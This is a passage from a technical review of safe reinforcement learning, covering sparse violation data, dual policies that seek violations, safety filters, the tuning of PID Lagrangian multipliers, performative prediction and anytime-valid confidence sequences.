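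The store could hold all two million training steps, so the early violations stayed in it, but they made up a shrinking share of the data. Each update used a batch of 256 samples. By our arithmetic, a batch contains two or three violations on average if 1% of the stored samples are violations, but 77% of batches contain none if the share is 0.1%.

Yang and colleagues then measured the error in the predicted danger on 100,000 states from four of the navigation environments. The errors peaked sharply at zero with the remedy and were much more spread out without it. These are absolute errors, whereas the theorem concerns relative error. Absolute error matters more for a policy that compares the prediction with a fixed threshold.

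The cost curves fit the same account. Without the remedy, cost still rose suddenly at times even at the end of training, whereas with it the cost stayed close to zero. In a task where a simple robot has to reach a goal past hazards, episodes averaged 0.61 violating steps without the remedy and 0.09 with it. The share of episodes with a violation can't exceed the average number of violating steps per episode, so at least 91% of episodes with the remedy had none.

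These results support the claim that more violating data improves the estimate. They are weaker evidence that safety itself makes the estimate worse, because Yang and colleagues measured the errors only after training, not as one policy became safer. The remedy also changes both which states the learner sees and how many of them are violations.

Some algorithms without the remedy had equally low costs. SAC-Lag, whose critic badly underestimated cost in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, also averaged 0.09 violating steps on the goal task, although it earned little more than half the reward. On a task that involved pushing an object, the remedy lowered the average from 0.78 to 0.44, but the results varied so much between seeds that the difference could be due to chance. A simple penalty method averaged 0.38 on the same task. An algorithm can therefore reach a low cost despite a shortage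 of violations, but the shortage may make it harder to combine a low cost with a high reward.

### A second policy that seeks violations

The remedy is to train a second policy, the *dual policy*, to break the constraint.

1. The main policy collects data as usual. The algorithm keeps a running average of how often it judges the main policy's actions safe.
2. When this share exceeds 95%, the dual policy starts to collect half of the samples. The total number of samples stays the same.
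3. The algorithm applies importance weights to the dual policy's data when it trains the main policy.
4. A limit on the KL divergence in both directions keeps the dual policy close to the main one.

In plots of the goal tasks, the main policy steers around the hazards, while the dual policy takes a similar route but goes through them. The violations therefore come from places that the main policy might reach.

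If the weights were exact, the weighted data would contain violations at the main policy's own low rate, but that rate would be estimated from more examples. Suppose the main policy has a violation rate of 0.1% and the dual policy 10%, and every violation by the dual policy has a weight of 0.01. A thousand episodes from the dual policy then contain about 100 violations and give a relative standard error of 9.5%, compared with 71% for two thousand episodes from the main policy (our arithmetic). Real weights vary, so the actual gain is smaller.

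The weights here are also only approximate. Yang and colleagues estimate how much more often one policy visits a state than the other from the single episode that reached it. Their divergence limit is 5, compared with 0.01 in the earlier Constrained Policy Optimization example. At that limit, by our arithmetic, a typical weight would shrink by a factor of about 150 at each step, to about 10⁻²² after ten steps. Either the policies usually stay much closer than this, or the later steps of the dual policy's episodes contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

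The remedy does harm when taken too far. Across eight environments, the average cost was 0.3% of the cost under PPO, a standard algorithm with no constraint. Doubling the divergence limit raised this figure to 6%, and starting the dual policy with 50% safe actions instead of 95% raised it to 2%. Most of both increases came from one task, in which a car pushes an object, so other tasks may be much less sensitive.

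Yang and colleagues intend the method only for simulators, where a deliberate collision does no damage. They say a system learning in the real world, where violations can do harm, would need additional techniques for exploring safely, such as allowing violations only inside a model of the environment.

### When a safety controller overrides the learner

Developers often install a safety filter on real equipment. The filter monitors the system and, when danger is near, replaces the learner's action with one from a trusted controller. This prevents violations, but the recorded data then reflect the policy and filter together. If a filtered robot completes 1,000 episodes without a collision, the policy's own satisfaction probability could still be very low.

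Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain a further problem in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. Suppose a learner intends to turn the wheel slightly too far in one episode and much too far in another, and the filter replaces both actions with the same gentle turn. The outcomes are identical, so a critic that records the intended actions cannot learn that the second was worse. Recording the executed actions avoids this confusion but leaves no data on the actions the filter blocked.

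Cao and colleagues studied the effect with a cart that has to balance a pole. The trusted controller always steered the cart toward position 0, while the learner's target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres away. A filter that switched abruptly to the trusted controller worked worse the farther apart the two targets were. With targets of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, the filter at first intervened less often as the learner improved, but after about 20,000 steps this decline stopped and the critic's error rose sharply. Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to frequent overrides, which create sudden jumps in the data that are hard for a neural network to fit.

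Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the learner's action with the trusted controller's. The trusted controller's share is zero well inside the safe region and rises smoothly to 100% at its boundary. The learner also adjusts a sharpness setting that determines how close to the boundary this rise comes. By our arithmetic, the trusted controller supplies 38% of the action halfway to the boundary at a setting of 1, and almost none at a setting of 25. AutoSafe had no violations over five seeds on each of four simulated tasks. The abrupt filter also prevented violations on two of the tasks, but on a task with a flying robot it averaged 50 violations and earned very little reward.

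The critic in these experiments predicts reward, so its divergence is only indirect evidence about safety estimates. A cost critic trained on the same data would have the same difficulty with intended actions. Its training data would also contain few or no violations, because both designs are meant to prevent them.

### Giving up on options that looked bad

A learner can also lose data by avoiding options that had bad early results. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this makes the average result of every option too low in expectation. They assume that a better record never makes the procedure less likely to choose an option, other things being equal. They also assume that if the procedure does not choose an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it chooses.

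An option that starts with bad luck gets few further trials, so its low average tends to stay low, while one that starts with good luck gets more trials, which bring its average back toward its true value.

One of their examples has two options and three trials. The learner tries each option once and then repeats the one that did better, choosing the first if they tie. Suppose the options are two routes, each with a true satisfaction probability of 0.9. If the first route has a violation and the second does not, which happens 9% of the time, the learner never returns to the first route, and that route's average stays at 0. Using their formula, we calculate that the expected value of the average is 0.86 for the first route and 0.896 for the second.

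This bias occurs alongside the selection bias described earlier. A route named in advance looks too dangerous on average, but whichever route ends up with the best record looks too safe. After three trials, the better of the two averages has an expected value of 0.986, well above the true 0.9.

When a learner avoids violations, the estimate for each route at least errs on the side of caution. The error becomes dangerous when a tester looks for violations and keeps returning to the situations that have produced them. The theorem then applies to the violation rate, and the estimate for each situation will be too low on average, because a hazardous situation that happens to pass its first few trials may never be tested again.

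Nie and colleagues also ran simulations with 500 trials spread over three options. A procedure that always favoured the option with the best average so far left a lasting bias in the estimates for all three. A procedure that also gave credit to options with few trials produced less bias, and the bias in its estimate for the best option soon disappeared. The theorem assumes that the options themselves stay fixed, so it does not directly cover a policy that changes between trials.

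### Finding rare failures with earlier agents

Pooling old episodes gave the learner a misleading average, but a tester can still use them to decide where to look for failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, a typical final agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who started it from random positions would need more episodes than all of training for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

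Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often. Uesato and colleagues used the training records to fit a network that predicts the chance of a fall, given a starting position and the stage of training. To find a failure, they drew many random starting positions, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeated this until it fell. They did the same with a simulated car that had to avoid hitting the walls of a racetrack, using the shape of the track in place of the starting position.

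| Task | Episodes to find a failure at random | Episodes with the predictor | Typical saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

These figures are medians over five agents. For the humanoid, training the predictor took 70 minutes and the search took about 6 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing. A simpler method usually beat random testing too. It started the final agent from positions where earlier agents had fallen. But one agent had learned to handle all of those positions and could still fall from others.

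A search of this kind finds failures but does not give their rate. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues chose starting positions with a probability proportional to the square root of the predicted risk, then weighted the results to correct for this choice. A position with a hundred times the predicted risk was ten times as likely to be chosen. Only the starting position needs a weight, so the ratios don't multiply over the steps of an episode. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor, provided that it never predicts zero risk for a position from which the agent can fail.

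Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes with this method and 510,000 with random testing. For driving, it took 750 and 11,000. The final agent generated all of these episodes, so the earlier agents influenced only the choice of starting positions.

The method also helped choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. Random testing recorded no falls for 36 of them, so it could not rank them. The predictor quickly identified the weaker agents and led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

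All these savings depend on the final agent failing in similar ways to the earlier ones. If the final agent has developed a new kind of failure, the predictor will rate those situations as low risk and the tester will rarely try them. The estimate is still right on average, but in a limited test it will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which requires at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

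The dual policy in more recent work by Yang and colleagues also supplies failures that the main policy rarely produces. They do not cite Uesato and colleagues, but they cite *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) as an example of using an adversary to generate challenging scenarios. They use the dual policy's failures to train the main policy, so a developer would still need a separate test to find out how often the finished policy fails.

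## Feedback through the penalty weight and through the environment

In many learners, the loop between the safety estimate and the policy runs through the penalty weight λ. A second loop runs through the environment when people respond to the policy. Either loop can settle or oscillate uncontrollably, depending on how strongly and how late each part reacts.

### A penalty weight that acts on old costs

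The classical rule raises λ when the estimated cost Ĉ is above the limit d and lowers it otherwise:

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(Ĉₖ − d)),

where η is a step size. With a limit of 25, an estimated cost of 35 and η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.1.

A simple linear model shows what delay does to this rule. Let e(k) be the true cost in round k minus the limit. Suppose that each unit of λ lowers the cost by b, and that the policy adjusts fully within one round. Raising λ by ηe then lowers the cost by bηe. If K stands for bη and the learner's estimate is m rounds old, the deviation follows

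e(k+1) = e(k) − K·e(k−m).

The deviation dies out only if K lies between 0 and 2cos(mπ/(2m+1)), where m is the delay in rounds. This upper bound is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round and 0.62 with a delay of two. We worked through K = 0.8 by hand, assuming that the cost had already been 10 above its limit for some time.

| Round | No delay | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
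| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | −14.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −15.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −10.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 21.5 |

With a one-round delay, the cost in round 1 is only 2 above the limit, but the learner still acts on the earlier reading of 10 and takes off another 8. The cost falls below the limit, swings back and slowly settles. With a two-round delay, the learner takes off 8 three times before it sees any improvement. By round 8 the deviation is more than twice what it was at the start, and the swings keep growing. In a real learner they would eventually stop growing, because neither λ nor the cost can fall below zero, but the cost could keep swinging above and below the limit.

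A stable loop can still overshoot. To avoid overshooting altogether, K has to be much smaller (our arithmetic):

| Delay in rounds | Largest stable K | Largest K without overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |

### Old data as a source of delay

Pooling old episodes creates a delay of this kind. If a learner averages the costs of its last w rounds, its information is on average (w−1)/2 rounds old. We calculate that the loop is then stable for K below 2w·sin²(π/2w), which is about 0.95 for five rounds and 0.25 for twenty. This limit is somewhat higher than for a pure delay of the same average age, because the average always includes the newest round.

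If a learner averages all its data since the start, its delay grows as it learns. In a continuous approximation of the model, its swings shrink only as the inverse fourth root of time, so halving them takes sixteen times as many rounds.

Using only the latest round removes the delay but makes the estimate noisier, and the noise reaches the policy through λ. If the estimation error has a standard deviation of σ in every round, the true cost then varies around the limit with a standard deviation of σ√(K/(2−K)). That equals σ when K is 1 and about 0.23σ when K is 0.1 (our arithmetic). A designer with few episodes per round therefore has to accept noise, delay or a slow response to violations.

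The loop doesn't correct a steady error in the estimate. Cost critics tend to underestimate after selection, so suppose a critic's estimate is 3 too low. The learner adjusts λ until the estimated cost equals the limit of 25, but the true cost is then 28. A chart of the estimated cost would show the limit being met, and better control of λ would only make the true cost settle at 28 more smoothly.

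### PID control

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the choice of λ as a control problem. The classical rule adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. In one of the paper's runs with a four-legged robot, both the cost and λ oscillated throughout training, with λ lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

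The delay model above doesn't fully explain that run. Stooke and colleagues collected new data for each update, so their estimates were not very old. They also found that a larger step size made the swings smaller and faster, whereas in the delay model a larger step size makes them worse.

A second simple model, in which the policy changes gradually, fits better. Here λ determines how fast the cost rises or falls, not its level. If pursuing reward raises the cost by a per round and each unit of λ lowers it by b per round, the cost swings around the limit like a weight on a spring. With small steps, the swing has size a/√(bη) and period 2π/√(bη) rounds. For a = 1 and bη = 0.01, the cost rises 10 above the limit and a cycle takes about 63 rounds. Making η four times as large halves both figures (our arithmetic). The model also produces the quarter-cycle lag, because λ rises while the cost is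 above the limit and so peaks when the cost falls back to it.

Real learners probably combine the two effects. When λ reacts too slowly, the cost drifts far before the penalty takes effect, and when λ reacts strongly to old data, the learner overcorrects. In the spring model, even a short delay makes the swings grow unless something damps them.

Stooke and colleagues added two terms for this purpose. Their rule is

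λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂),

where Δ is the current cost minus the limit and I is the running total of Δ, which cannot fall below zero. The last term, ∂, is the increase in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The letters P, I and D stand for proportional, integral and derivative.

The proportional term acts like friction in the spring model. It raises λ as soon as the cost is too high and lowers it as soon as the cost falls, without waiting for the running total to come down. The derivative term can raise λ before the cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost rises from 20 to 24, with I at zero and K_P and K_D both at 0.1. The proportional term contributes −0.1 and the derivative term 0.4, so λ is 0.3.

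They tested the rule on Safety Gym with a version of PPO. On one difficult task with the four-legged robot, integral control alone removed the swings only at high gains, where the reward also fell. At K_I = 0.1, λ jumped between extremes from round to round, so the robot had few steady rounds in which to learn the task. Adding a proportional term damped most of the swings over a wide range of K_I, and the reward stayed high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in their example.

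To compare settings, Stooke and colleagues added up each round's excess cost over the limit, without letting safe rounds cancel unsafe ones. They computed this total from the training data, so it describes the costs incurred during training. They did not test frozen policies separately.

The extra term that Wu and colleagues added to their objective acts much like proportional control. In the policy's update, it replaces λ with max(0, λ + c(Ĉ − d)), where c is a constant. With λ = 2 and c = 0.5, the effective weight rises to 4 as soon as the estimated cost Ĉ is 4 above the limit d. It falls to 0 when the estimated cost is 4 below the limit, even though λ has not yet come down.

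### How well the controllers hold up

Later comparisons of PID with the classical rule disagree. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between them, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, PID had a lower average cost (13.7 compared with 16.7), but 1% of its episodes had a cost above 83, compared with 64 for the classical rule. The paper evaluates saved policies separately elsewhere, but it used training data for this comparison to match Stooke and colleagues.

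The largest recent comparison, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), used 2,480 training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Most runs used fixed values of λ, to map how much reward a policy can earn at each level of cost. The paper then compares the best fixed λ, the classical rule and PID at two cost limits per task, with ten seeds each.

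No method was best in every case. On a navigation task with a limit of 10, PID ended with an average cost of 27.5 and the classical rule with 9.1. On another task, with a limit of 25, PID's average cost was 20.4 and the classical rule's was 25.4, and PID also earned more reward. By our count, the average cost at the end of training exceeded the limit in 7 of 16 cases for PID, 7 for the fixed λ and 4 for the classical rule, though some of the excesses were tiny.

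PID may do better than these figures suggest. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with no derivative term and the other two gains at 0.0001, which may have been too low for the controller to respond quickly enough. But a method whose gains must be retuned for every task is of limited use, because each setting tried requires another training run with its own violations.

The size of the gains matters partly because K includes b, the effect of λ on the cost, and b depends on the task. If a designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, the best policy stays the same, but λ has to be ten times as large to balance them. Stooke and colleagues point out that the balance between reward and cost can also shift considerably within a single run. They rescaled the two parts of the update to equal size at λ = 1, and in their example this made learning nearly identical across a hundredfold range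 of reward scales. Spoor and colleagues also used this rescaling, but the best method still varied with the task and the limit.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, blame the violations on λ lagging behind changes in the policy. Their controller, ADRC, estimates and offsets the disturbance caused by the changing policy. It also replaces the fixed limit d with a moving target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to d. They measured how often the constraint was violated during training on two simulated tasks, in which a racing car drives to a goal and a car pushes an object. TRPO and PPO learn from fresh data, whereas TD3 reuses stored data.

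| Learner and task | Classical rule | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, pushing | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, racing car | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| PPO, racing car | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TD3, pushing | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, racing car | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The improvement is large in most rows, but even the best result has violations in more than a quarter of cases. The rates also vary greatly between sets of runs. For TRPO with the classical rule on the racing-car task, the rate is 64% here but 87% in another table in the same paper.

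Much of the benefit may come from the moving target. The full ADRC formula is a PID rule applied to the gap between the cost and that target, plus a small correction for the target's acceleration. For PPO on the racing-car task, removing the target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, compared with 79% for PID. A gradually tightening target avoids abrupt changes in λ early in training by permitting violations at first. Those violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot the designer would have to decide whether they are acceptable.

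Tuning is harder with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tried PID settings like those of Stooke and colleagues on a task with several constraints and found that only a narrow range, around K_I = 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to give each state its own penalty weight. It reports that the network worsens oscillation, partly because it spreads high penalties from hazards to nearby safe states. The proposed remedy includes an immediate response to violations, to offset the delay in the learned weights.

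### When people respond to the policy

So far, this section has assumed a fixed environment. If the environment reacts to the policy, the learner can control λ perfectly and still predict the wrong cost, because its data record how people behaved under an earlier policy.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a framework for this problem. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome being predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app whose recommended road becomes congested because so many drivers take it. This can happen without anyone trying to deceive the app. In another of the paper's examples, bank customers do act strategically, changing their payment habits to look like better borrowers.

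The framework describes the reaction with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data distribution once a model with parameters θ is in use. In the basic version, as in Mandal's traffic-routing model, the data depend only on the model currently in use.

A developer who notices that the data have changed usually retrains. In repeated retraining, the developer deploys model θₖ, collects data from D(θₖ), chooses the θₖ₊₁ that does best on those data, and starts again, so each new model is fitted to the distribution that the previous model's deployment produced.

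Suppose delivery robots travel at θ km/h on a pavement shared with pedestrians, who keep further away from faster robots. Given how pedestrians behave at that speed, the best trade-off between delivery time and collisions is a speed of z = 4 + 0.5θ. The developer starts at 4 km/h and finds that 6 would be better. Once the robots travel at 6, the pedestrians retreat further and 7 looks best. Further retraining gives 7.5, 7.75 and so on toward 8, where retraining no longer changes the speed.

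If the pedestrians react more strongly and z = 4 + 1.2θ, the successive speeds are 4, 8.8, 14.6, 21.5 and 29.8, and only a physical limit stops the increase. Each retraining step is reasonable given its data, but each increase in speed makes an even larger increase look safe. The speeds can also diverge if the pedestrians react in the opposite direction. With a slope of −1.2, the speeds would alternate above and below the stable value, moving farther from it each time.

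The general condition uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε says how far the data can move when θ moves by one unit, with the move measured as the average distance by which one has to shift the data to turn one distribution into the other. The second quantity, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as θ or the data change. The third, γ, says how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. (Here γ is not the discount factor.) Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

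εβ/γ < 1,

and that the distance to the end point shrinks by at least this factor each time. If the robots' loss is ½(θ − z)², both β and γ are 1, so the condition reduces to a slope between −1 and 1.

The guarantee requires γ to be positive everywhere (strong convexity), which is not generally true for the loss of a neural network. *SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that doesn't need this assumption but has a weaker guarantee. The algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the model give almost no improvement on the data the model generates. A much better model for the same data may still exist, and an error that grows with ε keeps the algorithm from reaching the point exactly. The paper also cites a 2026 proof that finding a truly stable point is, in general, a problem for which computer scientists do not expect an efficient algorithm.

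### A stable policy may not be the best one

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best choice for the data it generates. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on its own data. With L(θ, D(θ′)) for the average loss of θ on data generated by θ′, the two definitions are:

- stable: θ minimises L(·, D(θ)), with the data held fixed
- optimal: θ minimises L(θ, D(θ)), with the data allowed to change

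In the convergent robot example, 8 km/h is stable. Suppose that the developer also cares about how much of the pavement the pedestrians give up, and adds z to the loss:

loss = ½(θ − z)² + z.

Retraining treats the pedestrians' behaviour as fixed, which makes the extra term a constant, so retraining still arrives at 8 km/h. But the speed determines z. At 8 km/h, z is 8 and the loss is 8. At 6 km/h, z is 7 and the loss is 7.5, the lowest possible (our arithmetic). If the developer deployed 6 km/h and then retrained, retraining would give 7 km/h, and further retraining would lead back to 8 km/h.

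Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, the developer collects data under the current model and sees whether retraining would change the model, whereas confirming optimality requires knowing how people would react to every alternative. Stability is a meaningful test, but passing it does not rule out a better policy that affects people's behaviour differently.

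The same distinction applies to a safety estimate. Let p(θ, θ′) be the chance that policy θ satisfies the constraint when people are used to policy θ′. A developer who tests a new policy in a simulator built from old recordings estimates p(new, old). After deployment, the relevant number becomes p(new, new), which the developer cannot estimate by running more tests in that simulator.

Early episodes in the real world can have this problem too. Suppose a cautious car's satisfaction probability starts at 0.99 and falls toward 0.95 as pedestrians learn that it always stops and begin to step out in front of it. If the probability moves a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.95 each week, it is 0.982 after one week and 0.954 after ten (our arithmetic). A test in the first week would accurately estimate that week's probability but overestimate it for the rest of the year.

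### Performative reinforcement learning

Mandal's model belongs to performative reinforcement learning, which applies the same ideas of stability and optimality to environments whose rewards and transition rule depend on the policy.

According to Chen and Huang (2025, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*), all earlier algorithms in the field aimed for a stable policy, including some designed for environments that adjust gradually, contaminated data, or several competing agents. A stable policy can remain a fixed distance from the optimal one no matter how long the learner retrains.

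Chen and Huang's algorithm searches for the optimal policy directly. It compares slightly different versions of the current policy, each in the environment it produces, and uses the differences in total reward to estimate which direction improves the policy, taking people's reactions into account. It then moves the policy partway in that direction and repeats. Chen and Huang prove that this reaches an approximately optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. In their experiments, it found better policies than repeated retraining did.

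The proof requires that the environment react only weakly to the policy, compared with the strength of a bonus for acting randomly. It also assumes that every state gets at least some minimum share of the visits under every policy. We evaluated the proof's formula for a small problem with 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a minimum share of 1%. Even if the rewards don't react at all and the bonus is arbitrarily strong, the transition probabilities must change by no more than about three billionths per unit of change in the policy. The bound is probably very loose, but it gives no assurance for environments that include pedestrians or drivers.

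The assumption of a minimum share of visits suits a safety constraint poorly because a good policy almost never enters hazardous states. This makes the minimum tiny and the condition even stricter. The method also requires observing how the environment responds to each variation of the policy. If the environment consists of real people, every variation is an experiment on them, and some variations will be less safe than the current policy.

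### Accurate predictions that harm patients

After deployment, a developer can collect data from the environment that the model has produced, but the data may not show whether the model is doing good or harm.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give those pupils extra help. If the help works, many of them graduate, so a useful model can look inaccurate after deployment.

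Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyze the reverse case mathematically in *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. They consider a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as survival, from a patient characteristic, and a treatment policy that uses the prediction. They compare patients' outcomes and the model's measured accuracy before and after doctors start to follow the policy. They prove that using some models harms a group of patients even though the model distinguishes survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before.

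Cancer treatment provides a plausible example, here with invented figures. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, half have fast-growing ones, and all have so far received radiotherapy. With treatment, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for six months. A model trained on these records predicts exactly these rates. Doctors then decide to spare patients this burdensome treatment if their predicted survival is below 50%, so patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive it. Without it, only 10% of them survive for six months.

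| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 80% | 80% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 10% |
| Survival, all patients | 60% | 45% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.85 |

AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model gives a random survivor a higher predicted survival than a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. By our arithmetic, AUC rises because the harm makes the two groups easier to tell apart. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

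A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with observed ones, would catch the change, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 10% survive. But the natural response is to retrain on the new data. The new model predicts 10% for that group, which is correct because the doctors still withhold treatment. The retrained model is performatively stable, with perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.85, while survival stays at 45%.

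Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, without retraining, then using it has not changed the outcomes it predicts. Such a model does not help in deciding on treatment, so good calibration at both times is a poor reason to trust a model meant to improve those outcomes.

The missing information is how the untreated patients would have fared with treatment. The new records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so reweighting those records cannot help. The older records do contain such patients, and a before-and-after comparison would show survival falling from 60% to 45%. But sicker patients or a change in other care could also explain a fall.

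The hospital could separate these explanations by randomly assigning patients to doctors who use the model or to doctors who do not, and then comparing survival. Changes in the patient mix or in other care would affect both groups alike. If survival were 60% in one group and 45% in the other, about 170 patients per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level (our arithmetic). This trial would measure the effect of using the model, however accurate its predictions are. To learn which patients benefit from radiotherapy, the hospital would have to randomise the treatment itself, which would be ethical only if doctors were unsure whether it helps.

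Randomising individuals works here because one patient's treatment hardly affects another's survival. It would work less well for the delivery robots. If half the robots on a street used a new policy, pedestrians would adapt to the mixture, and both halves would face the same altered behaviour. The developer would need to randomise whole districts instead, and wait for people there to adapt to the robots.

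## Safety estimates that stay valid during learning

A safety estimate can stay valid while the policy keeps changing if it describes something the changes don't affect, or if the learner gathers new evidence before each change. The four main approaches estimate, respectively, the average safety of past policies, the rules of the environment, the safety of the next policy, and the outcome of the next episode.

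### Confidence sequences

Developers check a safety estimate many times during training and often act on it. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, point out that constantly monitoring such intervals substantially raises the rate of false findings. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once, so a developer can check the estimate after every episode and stop at any time without invalidating the interval.

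The construction uses a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. If a gambler starts with £1 and the odds never favour her, her expected fortune is at most £1, whatever rule she uses for stopping. If she stops on reaching £20, her chance of getting there is at most 1/20, because that outcome contributes 20 times its probability to her expected fortune.

To apply this to safety, let Xᵢ be 1 if episode i satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not. Let Sₜ be the sum of Xᵢ − p(θᵢ) over the first t episodes, which is the surplus of satisfying episodes over the expected number. For a bet of size b, the gambler's fortune is

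Mₜ = exp(b·Sₜ − b²t/8).

It starts at 1. For any outcome between 0 and 1, exp(b(X − p)) averages at most exp(b²/8), a result known as Hoeffding's lemma. The next episode therefore never raises the expected fortune, and the chance that Mₜ ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives a bound that holds at all times with probability at least 1 − α:

observed frequency − p̄ₜ < ln(1/α)/(bt) + b/8.

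The argument uses only the expected outcome of the next episode, given everything that has happened so far. The learner can therefore choose each policy based on all earlier outcomes, and the episodes do not have to be independent.

With a single bet size, the margin never falls below b/8. Howard and colleagues use a different bet for each stretch of time and divide the error rate α among the stretches. We converted one of their bounds to yes-or-no outcomes. With s satisfying episodes out of t, it is

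p̄ₜ = s/t ± 0.85·√[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72·ln(10.4/α)) / t].

At 95% confidence, the margin that stays valid however often the estimate is checked is 0.065 after 1,000 episodes and 0.021 after 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which allows only one check, gives 0.043 and 0.014 (our arithmetic). Allowing unlimited checks therefore makes the margin about 50% wider.

However, the sequence covers p̄ₜ, the average of p over the policies so far, so it has the same bias as the pooled count. In the earlier example of a decline over 10,000 episodes, the interval after 8,000 episodes would run from about 0.85 to 0.89, although the current policy's p is 0.79. A better formula could not fix this, because the current policy has contributed only one episode to the count.

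### Following one candidate while the learner changes

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the moving average by estimating the value of one fixed policy from data that other policies collect. In a contextual bandit, each episode has a single action. For example, a doctor reads a patient's history, chooses a treatment and observes the result.

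Let π be the candidate policy and hₜ the policy that collected episode t. The method multiplies each outcome by π(a|x)/hₜ(a|x), where x is the patient's history and a the treatment. If the environment is fixed and there is overlap, the expected value of this weighted outcome equals the candidate's value in every episode. The running average of these expected values is therefore also the candidate's value, and the confidence sequence converges to it even though hₜ keeps changing.

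A developer can therefore save a copy of the policy at update 50 and estimate its safety while the learner continues to train. If earlier episodes influenced the choice of that copy, the estimate should use only later ones. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe gated deployment, in which the developer switches to a candidate policy as soon as they are confident that it is better than the current one. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) bases its estimates of policy values on the same sequences.

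The intervals depend on how much the weighted outcomes vary, and the largest possible weight does not enter the formula. Suppose a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most treated patients then have a weight of 5, but a few have a weight of 1,000. A method that relied on the maximum weight would give much wider intervals. In a simulation with a fixed sample size, the new intervals were also narrower than those of Thomas and colleagues.

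The method does not cover learners that always take the action they currently rate highest, because other actions then have no overlap. Applying it to episodes of many steps would multiply the weights together and reduce precision, as described earlier.

It also assumes that past actions do not affect future patients. The mix of patients may drift for other reasons, but then the candidate's value changes over time. When Waudby-Smith and colleagues simulated an abrupt change after 1,000 observations, the sequence designed for a constant value stopped covering the true value. Their alternative covers the candidate's average value so far, under any pattern of drift. If past actions do affect future patients, as with a performative distribution map, the interval still covers a well-defined average, but the developer can no longer use it to judge how the candidate would have done if it had been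 used from the start.

### Pooling what the policy cannot change

A model-based learner can avoid the bias of the pooled count because, in a fixed environment, the transition probabilities and the average cost of an action are the same under every policy. It can estimate them from all its past episodes and, before running a new policy, use them to calculate how that policy would do.

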